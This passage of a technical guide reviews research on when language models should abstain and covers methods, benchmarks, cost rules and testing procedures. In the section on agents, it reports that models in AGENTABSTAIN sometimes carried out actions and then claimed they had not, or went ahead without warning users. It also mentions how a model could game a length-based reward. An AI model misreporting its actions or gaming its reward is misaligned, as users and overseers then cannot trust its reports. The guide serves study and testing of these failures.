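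On their own, the three tests had an average abstain accuracy of .686 to .704, compared with .732 for the majority vote. But embeddings alone beat the vote on math and knowledge questions, scoring .842, and Granite Guardian alone beat it on questions about bias and misinformation, scoring .752. A system that handles one kind of question may therefore need only one test.

Trace Inversion beat the best older method in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, with an average gain of 8.7%. One exception was Knowledge Crosswords with gpt-oss-120b, where it scored .585 and COOPERATE scored .704. Trace Inversion needs three calls to the main model, compared with seven for COMPETE and eight for single-model COOPERATE, but it needs access to the model's written reasoning.

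The method's success at catching ordinary factual errors is harder to explain. A model can understand a question and still recall the wrong date, and the question reconstructed from its reasoning would then match the original. Yet Trace Inversion did well on MMLU, where the questions are answerable. Models may write vaguer reasoning when they don't know the answer, which would make the question harder to reconstruct, but the study doesn't test this.

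### Aspect-Based Causal Abstention: debating how to look at the question

Another method, Aspect-Based Causal Abstention (Nguyen et al., AAAI 2026), looks for disagreement within a single model by asking it to consider a question from several angles. In one example, three commercial models were asked "Who is the bell ringer of Notre Dame?" and answered "Quasimodo", who is fictional. They gave other valid answers when told to consider written records.

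The method uses two agents that debate which angles to consider, not the answer itself. A discovery agent proposes angles, and a critical agent removes those that are not factual, don't come before the question in time, or can't be compared with the others. Asked which sport was most popular in Japan in 2001, the discovery agent suggested location, time period and factual data. The critical agent rejected the first two because the question already fixes them. The agents then chose two kinds of data, participation in sports and viewer numbers. The discovery agent proposed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the critical agent proposed equal weights, and the discovery agent accepted.

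For each angle, the model writes two chains of reasoning and samples four answers. The program embeds the best-supported answer for each angle and calculates the weighted average of these embeddings. If the embeddings point too far from this average, the system abstains because of conflicting knowledge. If the average is close to the embedding of "I don't know", it abstains because of missing knowledge. Otherwise it combines the answers.

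The weights depend partly on a trust score from a formula used in causal statistics. As published, that formula always gives the plain average of the sampled answers' scores, because its correction term sums each score's difference from its own group's average, and those differences always cancel out. The scores are also log-probabilities, which are negative, so using them as weights would make the average embedding point in the opposite direction. Anyone building the method can use a simple average instead of the formula, but should convert the log-probabilities to probabilities first.

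Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with the "LLM collaboration" baseline from earlier. Their appendix describes this baseline as a review method in which three agents comment on the answer and a chair abstains if any of them expresses doubt. The table shows overall accuracy with GPT-4.1.

| Benchmark | LLM collaboration | Aspect-based method |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | .840 | .914 |
| KUQ | .733 | .768 |
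| AVeriTeC | .624 | .659 |
| MMLU with abstention labels | .687 | .696 |

The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, where the aspect-based method abstained on 96.4% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 51.2% for the review method. TruthfulQA has only 84 unanswerable questions, though.

The aspect-based method also makes about 25 model calls per question, compared with 5 for the review method. To test whether the extra calls explained the gain, the researchers increased the number of reviewers from 3 to 20. On a sample of 200 questions, this raised the review method's accuracy only from .659 to .669, while the aspect-based method scored .715. But another table lists that .715 alongside accuracies of .520 on answerable questions and .440 on unanswerable ones. Overall accuracy can't be higher than both, so at least one of these figures is wrong. Still, the comparison suggests that adding more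 reviewers of the same kind helps little.

Looking at a question from several angles doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake from all of them. On the MMLU version, GPT-4.1 failed to abstain on 209 unanswerable questions. In 170 of those cases, an audit by another model found no conflict or doubt across the angles, which together supported an invented answer.

### How reasoning training affects abstention

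All of these methods add a check to a model's answer. A reasoning model might need that check less, because it has time to notice that a question can't be answered. *AbstentionBench* tested whether models notice and abstain without a separate check. Researchers at Meta tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

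The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A hedge or caveat could count as abstention. A small judge model labeled the replies, and its labels matched those of human annotators 88% of the time.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill was built from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 from Qwen2.5-32B. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They were also worse at abstaining on math and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training focuses on, even though s1.1 answered more of the answerable questions correctly.

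Longer reasoning didn't help either. The researchers capped s1.1's reasoning at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Raising the limit improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention rate stayed flat on one math dataset and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Model size also made almost no difference, as Llama 3.1 abstained about as often with 405 billion parameters as with 8 billion.

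The researchers suspect that the training reward weakens abstention. They tested saved versions of Tülu 3, an open model, from successive stages of its training. Abstention improved for most types of question when the model was trained on example replies and human preferences. It then fell after the stage that rewarded answers a program could verify as correct. A model trained only on problems with definite answers is never rewarded for pointing out that a question has no definite answer.

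Some of the test questions are artificial, which may affect the results. For example, the researchers made math problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, but a user is more likely to leave out one detail than the whole problem. In their paper on Shopify's assistant, Xie and colleagues caution that altered questions may not resemble real requests or reflect the limits of a particular system.

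### Noticing that something is missing, then answering anyway

*AbstentionBench* also found that models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often this happens. They gave two reasoning models questions with missing information, mostly in math, science, history and medicine. A judge model read the reasoning to see whether the reasoning model had noticed the missing information. The researchers then checked whether the model abstained in its final reply.

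DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected the problem in 45.3% of cases but abstained in only 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%. So both models still answered in about 60% of the cases where they had detected a problem. This assumes that a model never abstains without detecting a problem, which held in all 200 abstentions that human annotators checked.

The gap between detecting missing information and abstaining accounts for less than half of the failures. Out of every 100 questions, DeepSeek's model failed to detect the missing information in about 55, and detected it but answered anyway in about 27. A remedy that only made the model abstain whenever it detected missing information would therefore raise its abstention rate to at most about 45%.

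The simplest remedy tested was a prompt telling the model to check first whether it had all the necessary information, to say so if something was missing, and otherwise to answer in as few tokens as possible. Another remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, trains the model to begin by stating whether the question is answerable, and to stop and abstain if it isn't.

| Model and method | Noticed missing information | Abstained | Right on answerable questions |
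|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no change | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, checking prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen, no change | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen, checking prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

For a builder who can't retrain the model, the prompt's results matter most. The prompt roughly tripled abstention in both models and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 3 points. If a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good, the prompt is worth using once about 12% of questions lack necessary information. The threshold for Judge-Then-Solve is lower, about 3% for DeepSeek's model and 5% for Qwen, because many of its extra abstentions on answerable questions replaced wrong answers.

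Training helped DeepSeek's model far more than it helped Qwen. Judge-Then-Solve raised Qwen's abstention rate by less than 7 points over the prompt and hardly changed how often it detected a problem. The near-perfect match between detecting a problem and abstaining results partly from the training, which rewards the model for stopping as soon as it declares a question unanswerable.

None of the models named in these studies is newer than late 2025, so current models may behave differently. Newer models do much better on AA-Omniscience, but that test consists of hard factual questions, so the improvement doesn't show whether they abstain when a user leaves out a necessary detail.

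### Rewards for shorter reasoning

Judge-Then-Solve gives a model a point for a right answer or a justified abstention and deducts one for abstaining on an answerable question. The model also earns points for following the format and for acting on its own verdict. For failures only, the reward is adjusted for length by at most 0.1 points either way. This adjustment favors shorter replies when the model answered but should have abstained, and longer ones when it failed to solve an answerable problem.

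In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) made length a larger part of the reward. They first compared reasoning models with people. In an exploratory study, 83 participants took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models tended to write more on the unanswerable ones, although they needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing.

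Their reward therefore penalizes whatever the model writes after that point. If the reasoning has n sentences and sentence k is the first to mention missing information, the reward is:

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the reply is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

A model that first mentions the problem in sentence 10 and correctly abstains earns .92 if it stops after 12 sentences, but only .63 if it continues to sentence 40. A model could cheat by delaying its first mention of the problem, but the researchers checked and found that the first mention stayed in roughly the same place or moved earlier.

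They trained four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models' abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by an average of 17.5 points according to the results section, though the abstract gives 14.7%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. A plain length penalty shortened the reasoning even more but lowered accuracy by 9 points.

Shorter reasoning may not explain the improvement in abstention, however. Rewarding only correctness also made the models abstain more, but their reasoning on unanswerable questions shrank only from 1,261 tokens to 1,170. With the new reward, it fell to 591, so the clearer benefit of rewarding brevity is that the models use fewer tokens.

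### Stopping the model when it voices doubt

A separate program can also stop a model when its reasoning shows signs of missing information or doubt, without retraining the model. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) listed 102 phrases that signal either one, such as "impossible to determine". They found the phrases by comparing models' reasoning on 400 math problems with their reasoning on unanswerable versions of the same problems. The program counts these phrases as the model reasons and stops it if there are too many. The system can then abstain or ask the user for details.

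One of their two rules sets the limit like this:

1. Run the model on a set of answerable problems.
2. Every 250 tokens, divide the number of doubt phrases so far by the number of tokens. Record the highest value for each problem.
3. Choose an acceptable rate of false stops, such as 5%, and set the limit so that only about that share of the recorded values exceeds it. With 99 problems, the limit is the 95th value in ascending order.
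4. On a new question, stop the model if its value goes over the limit.

If new answerable questions resemble the ones used to set the limit, the rule wrongly stops at most 5% of them. The tuning set needs only ordinary answerable problems, which are easier to collect than examples of everything users might leave out.

The researchers tested 12 reasoning models on four sets of math questions, most of which differed from the problems used for tuning. The two rules stopped the models on 47% to 75% of unanswerable questions and on fewer than 6% of answerable ones. The rules did worst on UMWP, where the models often finished reasoning before the first check at 250 tokens. Models that reason briefly therefore need more frequent checks.

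Prompts had a much smaller effect in the same tests. Without any intervention, the models abstained on 0.5% to 9% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the set. Telling them to answer only if confident raised the rate from 0.5% to 12% on the MMLU questions but barely changed it on the other three sets. A prompt asking them to criticize unreasonable problems had about the same effect.

These results are very different from those of Gu and colleagues, whose prompt raised abstention above 50%. The models, questions and judges differed, and so did the instructions. Gu and colleagues told the model to check whether it had all the necessary information, while the weaker prompts asked about its confidence or whether the problem was reasonable. A model can be confident about a number it made up to fill a gap. Tsvilodub and colleagues also warned their models that information might be missing,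 but the models still abstained less reliably than people did, so even a well-worded prompt may leave many failures.

The stopping rule can't catch a model that never mentions the missing information, and it requires a provider that shows the reasoning as the model writes it.

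## Choosing a procedure and testing it before use

A builder choosing among these checks can work in this order:

1. Decide which failures the check should catch: wrong answers to clear questions, questions with something missing or false, or both.
2. Set the cost of a wrong answer relative to the value of a right one.
3. Build a test set with answerable and unanswerable questions, and log the proposed answers.
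4. Measure simple baselines that take one or two model calls.
5. Add calls or models only if they raise the score by more than they cost.

The first decision determines which abstentions count as correct in the test. It also narrows the choice of check, since a prompt about missing information suits incomplete questions, while a check of the proposed answer suits clear questions that the model answers wrongly.

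### The break-even rule

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and an abstention scores 0. With the check, the system releases A right answers and C wrong ones, and withholds B right answers and D wrong ones. It scores A − LC, compared with A + B − L(C + D) if it always answered. The difference is LD − B, so the check raises the score when L is greater than B/D.

For ChatGPT on MMLU, the counts from earlier sections give a break-even cost of 1.4 for the challenge method and 2.1 for the more-information prompt. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 1.2 to 1.6 for the first figure and 1.7 to 2.5 for the second. With only 100 questions, the range for the challenge method would be 0.8 to 2.2, too wide to be very useful.

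A check that passes this test may still score lower than a different check or than never answering. The table gives the points earned per 100 MMLU questions at three penalties, calculated from Feng and colleagues' published scores for ChatGPT.

| Procedure | Calls | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 1 | 40 | −20 | −230 |
| More-information prompt | 2 | 25 | −6 | −115 |
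| Self-reflection | 2 | 34 | 1 | −115 |
| Agreement among repeated samples | 6 | 42 | 5 | −125 |
| Self-review with three experts | 8 | 44 | 23 | −48 |
| Challenge method | 7 | 31 | 27 | 14 |
| Never answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The challenge method outperforms self-review only when the penalty L exceeds about 2.6, well above its break-even value of 1.4. At a penalty of 10, it is the only procedure in the table that does better than never answering. The comparison puts repeated sampling at a disadvantage because its cut-off was the same for every penalty, whereas a builder facing a high penalty would choose a stricter one.

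The rule also scores every abstention as zero. If each abstention instead loses a fifth of a point for the user's wasted time, the challenge method's break-even penalty rises from 1.4 to 1.8, because the method withholds two answers in three. If a person answers the withheld questions, abstention may be worth more than zero, which would lower the break-even penalty. The scoring should also account for model calls and delays. Some errors do far more harm than others, so a system that handles both recipes and drug doses needs a separate penalty for each.

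### Putting a price on errors

It may be easier to decide how sure a system must be before it answers than to set a penalty for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper that proposes stating this confidence threshold in test instructions, gives a formula for converting it into a penalty. If a system should answer only when it is more than t sure, the penalty for a wrong answer is t / (1 − t). A 90% threshold gives a penalty of 9, and a 75% threshold gives 3, although the paper prints 2 for the latter.

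Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt is an unreliable way to get a model to abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that 11 frontier models hardly ever abstained, whether the stated penalty was 1 or 100. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A builder who adds both instructions at once could easily mistake the effect of the reply instruction for an effect of the threshold.

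Training may eventually fix this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method for training models to adjust their decisions to a target in the prompt. Without retraining, keeping the threshold in the program is safer. The program gets a confidence score, converts it to a probability using questions with known answers, and releases the answer if the probability exceeds t.

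The conversion may not work on new questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the result at a 75% threshold was worse than with the plain "I abstain" line. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a trained selector, an add-on to Qwen3-14B that predicts whether an answer is right. On TriviaQA, the model answered 30.9% of questions with the selector and got 14.5% of those wrong. With a calibrated self-reflection score, it answered 20.2% and got 23.0% of those wrong. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the selector still scored lower than never answering would have.

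### Building the test set

Each unanswerable question should be paired with an answerable one that differs in one detail. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents, uses such pairs and counts a pair as passed only if the agent acts on the sound version and abstains on the flawed one. An agent that always acts or always abstains scores zero, and one that chooses at random passes at most a quarter of pairs. The same design works for question answering. The test should also include real questions from the system's logs, since edited questions can be easier to spot.

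The share of unanswerable questions in the test set will rarely match real use. If half the test questions are unanswerable but only 5% of users' questions are, a cautious check will look better in the test than it would in use. To correct for this, the builder should count B and D separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, then weight the counts by how often each kind occurs in practice. The builder should also set aside part of the test set until every prompt and cut-off is final.

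The grading method also needs to be checked. In Moon's audit, a program that looked for matching answers and fixed abstention phrases agreed with hand-checked labels on 83.8% of replies, while a grader model agreed on 97.1%. Reading a few hundred replies by hand will show whether the grader wrongly counts hedged answers as abstentions.

### Simple baselines at equal coverage

The baselines should include always answering, never answering, a prompt that tells the model to check for missing information, self-reflection, and agreement among repeated samples. To compare two of them fairly, the builder should match their coverage, which is the share of questions answered. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and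 gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest about.

At equal coverage, a lower error rate can come from giving better answers or from choosing better which ones to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with this formula:

error rate among released answers = r / c − G − ((1 − c) / c) × P

Here r is the original error rate and c is coverage. G is the number of answers corrected minus the number spoiled, divided by the number released. P is the share of withheld answers that were originally wrong. If a check never edits answers, G is zero and P is abstain precision. In the worked example from the first section, r is .30, c is .60 and P is .50, so the error rate among released answers is .50 − .33, or about .17, which matches the 10 wrong answers among the 60 released.

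Zhang and colleagues used the formula to examine TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones, and neither rewards nor penalizes abstaining. They compared it with semantic entropy, applied to the same models before that training. On average, about 84% of the answers each method withheld were originally wrong. TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, with an average G of 5 percentage points.

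They therefore propose training a model only to answer accurately and using an adjustable cut-off outside the model to decide when to abstain. With a small classifier applied to the model's internal states, this approach had an average error rate 1.5 points below TruthRL's at equal coverage. The advantage came from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, and TruthRL did slightly better on the other two models. However, the cut-off can set coverage at any level, whereas retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstention moved coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

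All three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered factual questions from memory, so the result may not hold for models of other sizes or for other tasks. It still suggests that a builder who can't train a model should try a better answering model before paying for reviewers.

### Counting model calls

The number of calls follows from the algorithms. In the table, k is the number of reviewers or challenge passages, three by default.

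| Procedure | Calls | With k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| More-information prompt or self-reflection | 2 | 2 |
| Review by separate models | 2 + k | 5 |
| Review by one model as k experts | 2 + 2k | 8 |
| Challenge method, multiple choice | 1 + 2k | 7 |
| Challenge method, open question | 1 + 3k | 10 |

An open question needs k extra calls because a model has to propose each alternative answer. Feng and colleagues' overhead table lists fewer calls for the challenge method. It counts two calls plus one to each of the other models, or five in total with three challengers. That count allows for only one new answer, but the algorithm needs a new answer for each passage.

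Users will notice the delay more than the number of calls. The program can send both calls of the more-information prompt at once, because neither depends on the other. The challenge method needs three steps in sequence (the proposed answer, the passages and the new answers), but the calls within each step can run in parallel.

A builder who cares more about cost can run the challenges one at a time. If the first two both change the answer or both leave it unchanged, the third can't alter the majority, so the builder can skip it and save two calls.

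### Setting up the challenges

On a four-option question, three passages cover every alternative, so a larger k only repeats options. A single challenge takes only three calls, but when the model is wrong, a randomly chosen alternative is correct just a third of the time. An even k also requires a rule for breaking ties.

The number of changes needed to trigger abstention should depend on the penalty. For example, suppose a model is right 70% of the time and accepts a false passage 23% of the time, roughly the rate at which GPT-5.1 gave up right answers in the experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues. If, as before, passages act independently and a true one always convinces the model, abstaining after two changes would withhold about 9 right answers and 12 wrong ones per 100 questions. Abstaining after any change would withhold 38 right answers and 30 wrong ones. That stops 18 more errors but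 loses 29 more right answers, so it is better only if L exceeds 1.6. Real passages that support the truth sometimes fail to convince the model, so a measured result is better than this estimate.

The way a challenge is presented also needs testing. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) compares ways of presenting a claim to models that also receive search evidence. With neutral evidence, an insistent user raised gpt-oss's abstention rate by 41 points, while a confident statement in the assistant's own voice lowered Gemma's by 32 points. Nemotron almost never abstained. The speaker and the wording changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but a builder should settle both before choosing a cut-off and retest after any change of model. The best challengers have the lowest B/D at the coverage the system needs, and they may not be the strongest models.

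### Starting a debate only when it may help

Most questions don't need several models. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) compared a three-agent debate with a single model's answer, using Gemini 2.0 Flash on six sets of questions. On MedQA, the debate corrected a wrong answer in 11.9% of cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 6.6%. In the rest, the debate didn't change whether the answer was right, but it used about six times as many tokens as a single answer.

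Their system decides whether to hold a debate:

1. The model answers, argues for a plausible alternative, and states its confidence in both sides, all in one reply.
2. A program extracts 41 features from the question and the reply, such as hedging words, contrasts and readability.
3. A small classifier turns these features and the stated confidence into a score. If the score is below 0.7, the debate starts. Otherwise the system keeps the answer.

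Fan and colleagues trained the classifier on two datasets outside the six. On MedQA, the system was about as accurate as full debate (82.0% against 81.9%) and used 1,300 tokens per question instead of 4,034. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it reached 84.8% against full debate's 76.4%, mainly because it skipped many debates that would have changed a right answer to a wrong one.

This system always returns an answer, so a builder who wants abstentions can't copy it unchanged. It aims to skip the debate when the answer is right, or when the answer is wrong but debate seems unable to correct it. An abstention check should catch errors of the second kind. On MedQA, the system skipped the debate on 86.5% of questions, and about 18% of those answers were wrong.

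The classifier could, however, serve as an abstention check itself. On the 13.5% of MedQA questions where it called for a debate, the first answer was wrong 60% of the time. Withholding those answers would prevent about 8 errors and lose about 5 right answers per 100 MedQA questions, which is worthwhile if an error does more than 0.67 times as much harm as a right answer does good. This takes only one model call plus the classifier, but debate is better for these questions when the extra model calls are acceptable, since it corrected most of the errors.

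### Acting only on a cautious estimate

Another way to limit risk is to act only when similar past cases give enough evidence that the answer is right. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, apply this to three models that debate multiple-choice questions for up to four rounds:

1. After each round, the program averages the models' probabilities for each option. It records the top probability and its lead over the second.
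2. It finds the 128, 256 and 512 past questions with the most similar values and calculates how often the leading answer was right in each group.
3. It lowers each of these rates to allow for differences between the past questions and the new one, and again to allow for chance. The highest result is the estimate.
4. If the estimate reaches a set level, the system acts. If not, the debate continues, and after the last round the question goes to a person.

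The user sets a budget for wrong actions as a share of all questions. The program reserves part of it for statistical failure and part for information lost by reducing a debate to two numbers. In the tests, these parts were 3 and 2 percentage points. The rest sets the level in step 4, so a budget of 15% leaves 10% and requires an estimate of at least 90%.

This caution requires a lot of data. With the published settings, the allowance for chance is .076 for a group of 512 questions, so even if every answer is correct, the estimate is only about 92%. An estimate of 95% would take about 1,200 similar questions, all answered correctly. The guarantee also depends on assumptions that the program can test but not prove, including that future questions resemble past ones.

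On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the system acted on 71.1% of questions and was right on 93.9% of those. Its budget allowed wrong actions on up to 38% of all questions, and Wang and colleagues emphasize that it used only 12% of that budget. But acting on every final answer would also have stayed within the budget, since only about 16% of those actions would have been wrong. The same was true on the other five benchmarks, so staying within the budget proves little.

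A simple confidence cut-off did just as well, getting 93.8% right when tuned to act on the same share of MMLU-Pro questions. The more elaborate method is worth considering when someone has to declare a risk limit in advance and justify how the system will meet it. A builder who can tune a cut-off on recent data may not need the more elaborate method.

### When the system takes actions

The break-even rule assumes that abstaining changes nothing. An agent that books flights or sends payments can break this assumption by acting before it abstains. Some models in AGENTABSTAIN, when asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat, canceled the flight before discovering that they couldn't rebook it. Such a late abstention belongs with the errors in C, even if the model admits the problem in its final message.

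Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments, checking the log of tool calls as well as the final reply. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have declined. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best paired score, 59.5%. Newer models have since appeared, but the failures are still a useful guide for testing.

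On the tasks they should have declined, models went ahead without objecting in 19.7% of runs. In another 17.8%, they took no harmful action but did not tell the user that anything was wrong. In 2.6%, they acted but claimed they had not, though GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten runs of tasks that involved changing something. A test based only on the final reply would count many of these cases as successes.

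In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool result had revealed the problem. The models were also no more careful when a task involved changing something than when it only asked for a report.

The check therefore has to run before the action, and the program should enforce it:

1. Sort the tools into those that look something up, those that verify a condition, and those that change something.
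2. Complete the lookups and verifications for the whole task first. For the flight, this means confirming the new seat before canceling the old one.
3. Run the abstention check on the request, the planned action and all the tool results.
4. Block the action unless the check passes, and tell the user what is missing.

If conditions can change between steps, the system should repeat the check before each later action. Where possible, it should take a reversible step, such as holding a seat, instead of an irreversible one.

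### Signs of a failing check

| Sign | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The check withholds answers almost at random | Compare the error rate among withheld answers with the rate among released ones |
| Reliable accuracy is high because the system answers very little | Compare it with a simple confidence cut-off at the same coverage |
| The check abstains from unusual questions, whether or not they have answers | Score matched pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions |
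| The check reacts to wording or added text | Rerun it with paraphrases and with an unrelated passage |
| A second model approves the first one's mistakes | Count how often both give the same wrong answer |
| The model ignores the stated penalty | Repeat each question at several thresholds |
| A cut-off stops working on new subjects | Recalculate B/D by subject and on recent questions |
| An agent reports that it stopped after it had already acted | Compare its reply with the log of tool calls |

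Repeating questions at several thresholds can reveal inconsistent decisions that the average abstention rate does not show. A model that follows the rule may answer a question at 50% and abstain at 90%, but it should never abstain at 75% and then answer at 90%. In Moon's tests, one model made this kind of inconsistent decision on up to 40% of questions.

A builder can also estimate the confidence threshold a model uses. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes fitting a curve to a model's decisions to find the confidence level at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. If the builder wants answers only above 90% and the estimated threshold is 60%, the model is answering too readily. This comparison is valid only if the confidence scores match how often the model is right, so the builder has to check their calibration first.
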